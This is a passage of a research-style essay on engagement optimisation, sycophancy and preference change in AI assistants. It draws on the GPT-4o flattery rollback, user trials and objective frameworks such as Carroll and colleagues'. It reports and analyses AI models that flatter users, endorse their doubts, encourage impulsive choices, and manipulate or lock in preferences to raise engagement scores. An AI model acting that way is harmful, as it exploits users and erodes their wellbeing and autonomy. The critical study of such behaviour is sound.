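Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back. They didn't measure whether users felt better or lonelier, neglected other things, or wished they had stopped. They also didn't examine what the winning replies had in common. A better story would lengthen conversations, but so would a character who begged the user not to leave. Even an extra second's delay shortened conversations by 3%.

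For an entertainment app, more use may often mean more enjoyment, but the averages don't show whether that was true of every user. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 news report about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on the same company's platform. They suggest that training for engagement could have contributed to what the chatbot wrote, but they have no direct evidence for this.

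### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

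Besides the extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable replies. It had also found that memory increased sycophancy in some cases, though not in general.

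OpenAI had made many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH won the usual trial on a small share of users. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" but doesn't single out return visits.

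A team at OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's manner tried HH and found that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh a general impression against good scores and happy users. It launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

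The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version had the problem too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

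### Short-term approval or return visits?

Approval and return visits both played a part, at different stages. GPT‑4o's extra flattery most likely came from training on immediate approval. A thumbs-up rates one reply, so this part of the reward was myopic. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who investigated the failure similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

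OpenAI considered users' return visits when choosing between finished versions of its chatbot. HH, the version it chose, couldn't have learned to flatter from them because its training was already over. Return visits did count in HH's favour, but it is unclear how much, since users also preferred its replies and it might have been chosen for that alone.

These accounts don't show that HH changed what its users wanted. People may have returned more often because they already enjoyed praise. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that a company rewarded and then selected flattery than that a chatbot changed people so that they would come back.

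It also shows how an average can mislead, since users in the trial liked HH on the whole, while many of those who spoke up after the launch disliked it. Neither group's reaction would reveal harm to a small minority. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but a trial could miss serious effects on such a small share of users.

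### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, as the company had argued before, that return visits are a sign of usefulness. In August 2025, OpenAI distinguished return visits from time spent in the product. It said that it wants people to finish what they came to do, and that spending less time is often a sign of success. It argued that people will want to keep subscribing if ChatGPT really helps them.

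Return visits are some evidence that a chatbot serves its users well. People abandon tools that don't work, and someone who gets a quick answer and returns next week has probably been well served. Chai's results also suggest that retention depends on more than keeping people talking. But return visits are not sufficient evidence, because they also rose for HH, a version that OpenAI then withdrew as bad for users.

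In its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. By August, the company reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, so that it would not look only at whether people liked an answer in the moment. This could catch flattery that pleases users at first but soon annoys them, just as measuring over a longer period can reveal the delayed harm of clickbait.

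A satisfaction survey taken after several months would be less reliable for people who had come to value the flattery. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In such a survey, they might well have favoured GPT-4o. Whether that would be a reason to bring it back depends on whether their attachment had been good for them, which a satisfaction score can't show.

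Return visits remained important to OpenAI. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

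## Are people better off after weeks or months with an assistant?

A satisfaction score can't show whether an attachment has been good for someone, so researchers have begun to follow users for weeks and measure outcomes such as loneliness, mood and social contact. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that such studies are necessary because the usual safety tests cover one session at a time and miss effects that build up over many. Several randomised trials now exist, but they mostly measure these outcomes, so they are more informative about chatbots that people confide in than about the writing assistant, whose user mainly risks losing a skill.

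### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

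By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Every group used it, so there was no comparison with people who didn't, and the time of year could explain both changes.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day did worse on all four main outcomes, after adjusting for their starting scores. They were lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10) and more compulsive or harmful use (0.04). But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness on day one wouldn't account for that. The average participant also used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial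 provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

The evidence about the voices is firmer because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than those with text. But for a given amount of use, they ended the month less emotionally dependent than the text group and slightly less lonely. This suggests that a feature can raise engagement without harming the user. However, the advantage faded among people who talked longest. The comparison is also harder to interpret because it adjusts for time spent talking, which the voice itself affected.

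A longer study has the same problem of shared causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. But a shrinking social life could both lower someone's well-being and lead them to a chatbot. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and a statistical correction can't fully make up for the missing answers.

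### Wanting to continue and benefiting

Researchers have to control an assistant's behaviour to separate its effects from those of users' circumstances. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made it more "relationship-seeking", meaning warmer, more humorous, and readier to claim feelings and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could vary the vector's strength, or dose, and used five doses between −1 and +1. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like Llama at a dose of about +0.28.

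In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. The table compares people who used the relationship-seeking versions with those who used the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows use 100-point scales.

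| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was | No significant difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
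| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting more of it. Participants gradually came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more, but those with warm versions were still sadder at the end of each week and keener on AI companionship, and they were no healthier. Of all participants, 23% came to want the conversations more while liking them less. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would add one person to this group.

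That pattern describes trends in a few ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the end of the study may explain part of the rise. A test of behaviour also gave a weaker result. Participants could spend a little extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% chose to, but on average those with warm versions did so no more often than those with cold ones.

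Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5, and people found the warmest version less appealing. A developer who tuned a model to maximise any of these would therefore stop at moderate warmth, not much more than ordinary chatbots had in 2025, and users might not notice anything unusual.

The increased intention to seek companionship is some of the best evidence that an assistant's manner can cause a preference shift in real people. The effect took repeated use, since people who had only a single conversation showed no significant effect a month later. But participants only reported an intention, which they may not have acted on, and the cold versions may have put people off. The trial supports one condition of the argument about long horizons, that users can change in a direction that would bring more use. It doesn't support the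 condition that training finds and exploits such a change, because the researchers chose the model's manner themselves.

People's first-session ratings in the trial exaggerated how engaging they would later find a warm model. The trial suggests that a developer who used ratings from the twentieth session instead would avoid much of this error but still favour warmth. A developer who counted return visits might favour it more strongly, if people come back because they want to continue.

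Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found a similar gap between appeal and benefit when they tested flattery (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). For three weeks, 1,364 Americans had either no chatbot or a version of GPT-4o instructed to affirm their views, stay neutral or challenge them. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often something unwise they had done or were considering.

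People with the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. This measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They spent as much time with others as before, and their mood was no worse, but they came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice over advice from friends and family. In a separate test, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Earlier experiments on sycophantic advice measured reactions to a single conversation. This three-week experiment suggests that a version people prefer at first can later leave them slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

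Memory on its own had much less effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it made the model seem a little more like a friend but had no detectable effect on how much people liked the model or on their health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a memory of the previous days, another's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the third's had neither. All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot at much the same rate. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions, and at first it made them less willing to follow its advice. Disclosure of personal details did grow faster among people whose chatbot had a memory, although they didn't report this.

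These results don't settle whether personalisation is safe, because neither model was trained to raise a score by using what it remembered. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the harm came from that kind of training, which taught a chatbot to treat susceptible users differently.

### What happens when people stop

Researchers can also study an assistant's effect on its users by taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

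Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). This group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18) and felt more supported by others (by 0.10). Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. Most (84%) had used it most often for practical tasks, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had replaced small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Participants described this in only 8% of the written accounts, and in 42% they reported little or no change in their social lives.

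If the explanation is right, a perfectly honest assistant that answered the recipe question would make people lonelier even if it never flattered them or tried to keep them talking. The experiment compares having an assistant with not having one, so it can't show that anything OpenAI optimised for was responsible.

The result is also somewhat uncertain, despite the random assignment. Participants knew which group they were in and may have made an effort to see people. To join, they had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who valued it more. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group, and a difference like that can distort a comparison. But about a fifth of those who finished the longer break had used an assistant during it, which probably made the measured effect smaller. Two weeks without AI made no significant difference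 to mood, broader well-being or hours worked, though hours are a poor measure of how much people got done.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while how much they used it each day made no difference. An effect that builds up over months would produce this pattern, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways. After the break, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but usage records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference. The evidence that a break reduces habitual use is therefore weaker than in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, which measured use directly.

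Some assistants seem to help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish among students. Compared with the control group, students with the app became slightly less lonely over time (β = −0.03), gained a slightly stronger sense of belonging (β = 0.04) and maintained some positive moods better. The analysis included students who hardly used the app, so regular users may have gained more. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term. In a 2025 trial by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, however, people readily followed ordinary personal advice from a chatbot but had no lasting gain in well-being.

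All these effects are small, and they include both benefits and harms. The questionnaires also leave out much of what people use assistants for. Someone who finishes a tax return in an hour instead of a weekend has benefited, even if their loneliness score stays the same.

### Rare harms in real conversations

Trials of this size can't detect very rare harms. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* gives some idea of how rare they are. It used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

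The most common severe case was a risk to the user's beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because the method can only detect what users mention in the same conversation.

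Users gave the flagged conversations above-average ratings, but where there was actual harm, ratings varied with the kind of harm. They were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their values, which they often regretted. Ratings can therefore help a developer detect harm that users recognise, but the developer may mistake harm they don't recognise for success. These figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

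Anthropic also tested whether its usual kind of reward model would encourage such behaviour. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answers. Picking from more answers didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. On these artificial prompts, the reward model seemed neither to encourage nor to discourage such replies, although raw thumbs-up ratings might have encouraged them.

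The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects a change in Claude, in its users or in who leaves ratings. Because they analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, they also can't tell whether a user later recovered, or would have come to believe the same things without Claude.

### The missing experiment

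These trials varied an assistant's manner, its memory or people's access to it. None compared assistants trained for different goals, so none could test whether long-horizon optimisation makes an assistant act less in its user's interests. Such a test would need versions of the same assistant trained for different targets and horizons, and users who stayed with them for months.

For the writing assistant, a developer could start from one model and train four versions.

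| Training target | Horizon of one day | Horizon of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences the user takes from the assistant | Version A | Version B |
| Quality of what the user writes alone | Version C | Version D |

The developer would train these versions on one set of users, stop training, and then randomly assign new users to them. A fifth group would write without an assistant. Each version should come from several training runs, because a model can pick up an accidental habit in a single run, as when Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye from users' heart emojis.

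Users would need to stay in the study for at least six months, and the researchers would have to keep testing those who stopped using the assistant. Besides reliance, they would measure unaided writing, time saved, contact with other people, and what users wanted from the assistant at the start and later. As in the experiment proposed for recommenders, everyone with an assistant would switch to the same plain version at the end, to show whether the users themselves had changed.

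Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the deactivation experiment. By the rule of thumb used earlier for trials, detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,600 people per group. With five groups and a fifth of participants dropping out, the study would need to start with about 10,000 people.

Comparing versions A and B would isolate the effect of the horizon. If B's users relied on it more than A's users relied on A, and wrote worse alone, the longer horizon would be responsible. If A and B had similar effects but both left users writing worse than C and D did, the target would matter more than the horizon. If all four groups differed from the people without an assistant but not from one another, the cause would be having an assistant at all, as we would expect from Zhao and colleagues' explanation of loneliness.

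Training takes the longest because each round of feedback for versions B and D takes 90 days. Simulating users would be faster but couldn't show how real people change.

Testing version B also poses an ethical difficulty because it might harm the people who use it. Participants would have to know this and be able to leave, and the researchers would need rules for stopping early. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the team. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who are told researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently.

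Universities could run a small version of this experiment with an open model, but only a large developer has both the users and the means to train a leading assistant several times. The developer would have to run its usual trials of candidate models for months and measure more than how users rate the assistant and how much they use it.

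## When a user's preferences change, which of them should the assistant serve?

A developer could run that experiment, find that its assistant changes what people want, and still not know whether to prevent this. Even if the developer cares only about serving the user, it has to decide which of the user's preferences to serve when earlier and later ones conflict.

Carroll and colleagues begin with an example of a user whose preferences change. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant must either refuse, as she first asked, or place the order she wants now.

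The assistant may also have caused the change. If its developer trained it to maximise Alice's later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet, but this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### Eight objectives and one case

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which versions of the user score the assistant's actions. An invented version of Alice's case illustrates the differences. Alice is "careful" while she wants to eat well, and "carefree" once she wants fast food and has stopped worrying. Careful Alice scores a month of healthy food at 3 and a month of fast food at −6, while carefree Alice scores them at −6 and 10. Both score a month without the assistant at 0. On her own, Alice would stay careful for three months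 and then become carefree.

The assistant can follow one of three plans for six months:

- **Taking orders.** It orders whatever Alice wants at the time and doesn't influence her, so she gets healthy food for three months and fast food for three.
- **Coaching.** It encourages her and orders only healthy food, and she stays careful throughout.
- **Soothing.** It tells her not to worry and orders fast food from the start. She is careful in the first month and carefree from then on.

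The table gives each plan's total score under each objective.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Taking orders | Coaching | Soothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Alice as she is each month | 39 | 18 | 44 | Soothing |
| Final | Alice as she is at the end | 12 | 18 | 60 | Soothing |
| Initial | Alice as she was at the start | −9 | 18 | −36 | Coaching |
| Natural-shift | Alice as she would have been each month without the assistant | 39 | −9 | 12 | Taking orders |
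| Constrained | Alice as she is each month, but the assistant may not alter how she changes | 39 | Not allowed | Not allowed | Taking orders |
| Myopic | Alice as she is now, for this month only | 3 | 3 | −6 | Taking orders or coaching |
| Privileged | A version the developer trusts, here careful Alice | −9 | 18 | −36 | Coaching |
| ParetoUD | Careful and carefree Alice, separately | −9 and 12 | 18 and −36 | −36 and 60 | No assistant |

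The case for the real-time objective is that whoever lives through a month should judge it. Soothing scores best under this objective because the five months Alice rates as good while carefree outweigh the one she rates as bad while careful. The objective therefore rewards the assistant for undoing the resolution it was supposed to support.

The final objective scores every month by Alice's last preferences, because people often judge better once they know how things turned out. But careful Alice's objection to the month she hated then no longer counts, which gives the assistant even more reason to change her.

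Under the initial objective, Alice's later preferences don't count, so the assistant seems to gain nothing by changing them. Coaching scores highest, and it would still do so if her health recovered in the second month and she had every reason to relax.

The natural-shift objective avoids this by letting Alice's standards change as they would have without the assistant. But she would have given up after three months, so the assistant starts ordering fast food in the fourth, even though she had asked it to refuse. An assistant with this objective can't help her do better than she would have done alone. The constrained objective has the same result here but is stricter, because it forbids every plan that alters how she changes, even one she would welcome. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it leaves the assistant with nothing to do.

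A myopic assistant ignores the future, so it has no reason to invest in changing anyone. It also has no reason to choose the plan that would keep Alice on track, because coaching and taking orders both deliver healthy food in the first month and both score 3. A myopic assistant may still use quick forms of influence, such as clickbait.

With the privileged objective, the developer chooses one version of Alice as the right judge, and the result depends entirely on that choice. The developer might choose an imagined Alice who is calm and fully informed, though nobody can consult her. If the developer chose carefree Alice instead, soothing would score highest, with 60 points.

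Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between versions of the user. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every possible version of the user must find the plan at least as good as having no assistant. Among the plans that pass, the assistant follows one that can't be made better for any version without making it worse for another. Careful Alice rejects an assistant that takes orders or soothes, and carefree Alice rejects one that coaches. No mixture of healthy food and fast food would satisfy both, so the assistant gives Alice no help.

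ParetoUD works better when the versions disagree less. If carefree Alice scored healthy food at −1 instead of −6, five months of healthy food and one of fast food would be worth 9 to careful Alice and 5 to carefree Alice. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think either is better than staying undecided, so the assistant may encourage either.

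Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or makes the assistant too cautious to be very useful. A developer may also adopt one of these objectives without noticing. Training on ratings that users give after every reply approximates the real-time objective, and training on a single rating at the end of a conversation approximates the final objective. Learning a user's preferences once and then training on long simulated conversations with that user approximates the initial objective.

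### How serving earlier preferences causes lock-in

Serving the preferences a person started with can lock those preferences in. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The chatbot learns what Charlie approves of at the outset, when he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and its training then rewards it for meeting those standards. It may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

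An assistant can also cause lock-in by limiting what a person tries. The paper describes a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes. Each time the player puts an onion in a pot, they come to like that job more. A robot that serves the player's initial tastes therefore has a reason to block the way to the onions to keep those tastes from changing, even when using the onions would raise the team's score.

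Regularly updating the assistant's model of a user's preferences doesn't necessarily help, because if the assistant has kept those preferences from changing, the user will confirm them when asked.

Tomašev and colleagues calculate how far such an assistant could hold its user back. In their model, circumstances change at a steady rate, and so do the values that would suit them. The user adapts at rate w, the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength α, and it updates that picture at rate λ. In the long run, the user's values lag behind circumstances by

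$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w} \text{ steps}$$

The lag is 40 steps with the paper's standard settings of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 20. Raising λ to 0.5 makes the assistant update its picture faster and cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24.

The assistant's picture of the user is always 1/λ steps behind, or 10 steps with the standard settings, however strongly the assistant pulls on the user. The two therefore still suit each other while both fall behind, and the user has little reason to notice or to stop using the assistant. These results depend on the assumption that some set of values suits each situation best, which is easier to accept for work habits than for moral convictions. The assistant's pull on its user is also assumed rather than measured in real people.

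Locking users into their old preferences does harm even when those preferences were good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. Someone whose assistant efficiently achieves the goals they had last year, rather than their current ones, has lost part of that control.

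Serving a user's initial preferences can also change the user, even into someone who rejects those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant serving his initial preferences should still push him into poetry and keep him there, because he would have approved before he changed.

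The natural-shift and myopic objectives also favour pushing Derek into poetry. Under the final objective, the best policy is for the assistant to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that he is ambitious again when he evaluates everything that happened, and approves of it. Under the real-time objective, which served Alice badly, the best policy is to leave Derek alone.

### Past, present and future selves

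The example of Derek the poet comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which considers someone who wanted above all to be a poet when young and no longer wants it at all. The young person wanted to be a poet whether or not they would still want it later. Few people would say that the older person now has a reason to write poems. Yet many who wouldn't say so think they should take their own future desires into account, for example by saving for a retirement they don't yet care about. Parfit uses this contrast to argue against the view that every part of a life should count equally, since that view seems to imply that past desires count too.

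Alice's request has the same form as the young poet's wish, because she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests whatever she came to want. Asking for this kind of help is useful only if past desires keep some authority, but nobody could change their mind if those desires kept full authority.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't rely on their present preferences, which parenthood may change, or on their future ones, which depend on the choice and which they can't yet imagine. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to find out who they would become. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul to argue that an assistant tied to someone's current values could keep them from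 having such experiences.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise, in which people choose according to a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value. A simplified version for Alice gives careful Alice's scores a weight of w and carefree Alice's a weight of 1 − w, and lets both judge all six months. Coaching is then worth

$$18w - 36(1-w)$$

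which is above zero only if careful Alice gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Soothing is worth −36w + 60(1 − w), and is the best plan if she gets less than five-eighths. Between those two values, she is better off without the assistant.

The compromise makes the disagreement precise, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and both Alices have to use the same scale. If carefree Alice gives scores twice as extreme for the same strength of feeling, halving them to correct for this lowers the weight careful Alice needs for coaching to be worthwhile from two-thirds to half.

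All these approaches treat a person's preferences at any one time as settled. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people whose preferences are still forming, such as someone who takes a music class to learn to love music they don't yet appreciate. They only partly understand why the music is worth the effort, and will fully understand it only once they become the person they hope to be. The writing assistant's user starts in a similar position. They want to write better but can't yet tell what is wrong with a clumsy sentence, so they may prefer the polished paragraph to the lesson.

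People who aspire to a new value need teachers, and Callard's account of aspiration gives an assistant a reason to look beyond what its user currently enjoys. But acquiring the value is, in Callard's words, "not work someone can do for or to you". An assistant that installed a love of music or good prose in its user would skip the work that makes the value the user's own.

### Three tests of legitimate influence

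If no version of the user has the final say, we can instead ask whether the change came about in an acceptable way. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. An AI system can therefore do wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. This explains what is wrong with both soothing Alice and locking Charlie in, but it requires a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

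The simplest test is whether the user endorsed the influence beforehand. It gives a plausible answer for Alice, who asked for coaching but didn't ask to have her worries soothed away. It fails for Diana, who is glad of her fitness assistant's nudges only once she has exercised, and for Derek, who would have endorsed becoming a poet but is miserable as one.

Asking whether the user endorses the influence afterwards gives better answers for Diana and Derek. But the user converted to conspiracy theories also approves of what the recommender did, and so does carefree Alice. If an assistant changes what someone values, their later approval may result from the influence and so can't justify it. Requiring endorsement both before and after would exclude these cases, but would again forbid the nudges to Diana.

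The converted user's scores are identical to Diana's, so any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. Any reason to treat them differently must come from something else, such as how exercise affects Diana's health, whether the conspiracy theories are true, or how the change happened.

This is why it is appealing to judge how a user's preferences were changed. Influence might be legitimate if it is honest, gives people reasons they can assess and leaves them free to refuse. Ammann proposes considering how far the person directs the change themselves. By this test, soothing Alice is wrong if the assistant reassures her because reassurance raises its score, whether or not her health has improved.

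But good influence doesn't always work through reflection. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. Huck's sympathy for Jim has changed him for the better, though he never reasoned his way to it and his considered judgement opposes it. A test that accepted only reasoned changes would reject this one in favour of that judgement.

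An honest process can also lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the writing assistant says only true things, but often mentions the time it saves and never the practice the user is missing. The user thinks it over, freely agrees and gradually stops writing. Every step would pass a test of honesty and free choice, but the assistant was wrong to leave out the lost practice.

Self-direction is also hard to apply when people restrict their own later choices. Alice freely arranged for the assistant to refuse her later requests. If the assistant now refuses, it carries out one of her own decisions by overriding another.

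The three tests are still useful as warning signs. Influence that a user didn't ask for, wouldn't defend afterwards and couldn't see happening is hard to justify. When the tests give different results, as they do for Diana, a developer has to judge the particular change.

### Noticing that someone has changed

An assistant also has to notice that its user's preferences have changed before it can decide how to respond. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models do. In one of its examples, a user who likes to discuss ideas through Socratic questions becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. If she then asks whether to seek her staff's respect or their affection, an assistant that replies with more questions is acting on a preference that it remembers correctly but that she no longer holds.

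The researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, about 4,300 turns per user. Some preferences changed after a life event, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preference. Models then answered 4,245 questions by choosing which of five replies would suit the user now. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies usually suited the old one, so a model that spread its errors evenly would pick that reply in 25% of its wrong answers.

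All 25 models picked the outdated reply more often than that, in an average of 29.2% of their wrong answers. They were also less accurate about changed preferences than about unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Old preferences therefore had a consistent but modest effect, and most of the errors had other causes. The effect was stronger in a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. The outdated reply made up 47.7% of wrong answers in that version, so the length and age of the conversation were not the only reasons the models failed.

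Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, had similar trouble. When Li and colleagues gave them 200 questions along with only the relevant conversations, the models answered 27% and 58% correctly. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Better memory is therefore unlikely to be enough, because a search of old chats for a user's taste in discussion won't necessarily find the one about a promotion.

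Nobody trained these models to serve a user's initial preferences, so this problem is milder than the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. But it can affect the user in a similar way if the assistant keeps acting on preferences they no longer hold.

To make the simulated changes realistic, the researchers also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Large changes in everyday preferences are fairly common, although some of them may reflect careless or inconsistent answers.

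An assistant can also update too readily. Three people read the event and the old preference for 60 of the questions, and the majority agreed with the intended new preference in 87% of cases. In the rest, a reasonable reader would have guessed a different preference. Some new chief executives still enjoy Socratic questions, and an assistant that stopped asking such questions because of a promotion would be acting on a stereotype. The large gain from one explicit sentence suggests that asking the user would be easier than guessing.

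### Asking the user

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang makes a proposal based on asking the user. Lang considers a personalised adviser that keeps two pictures of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become, and gives advice meant to help them become that person. The adviser then faces what Lang calls the anchoring problem. It can "drop anchor" and keep the values the user started with, which risks locking the user into them, or it can "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever the user says now, which risks treating every lapse as a change of heart.

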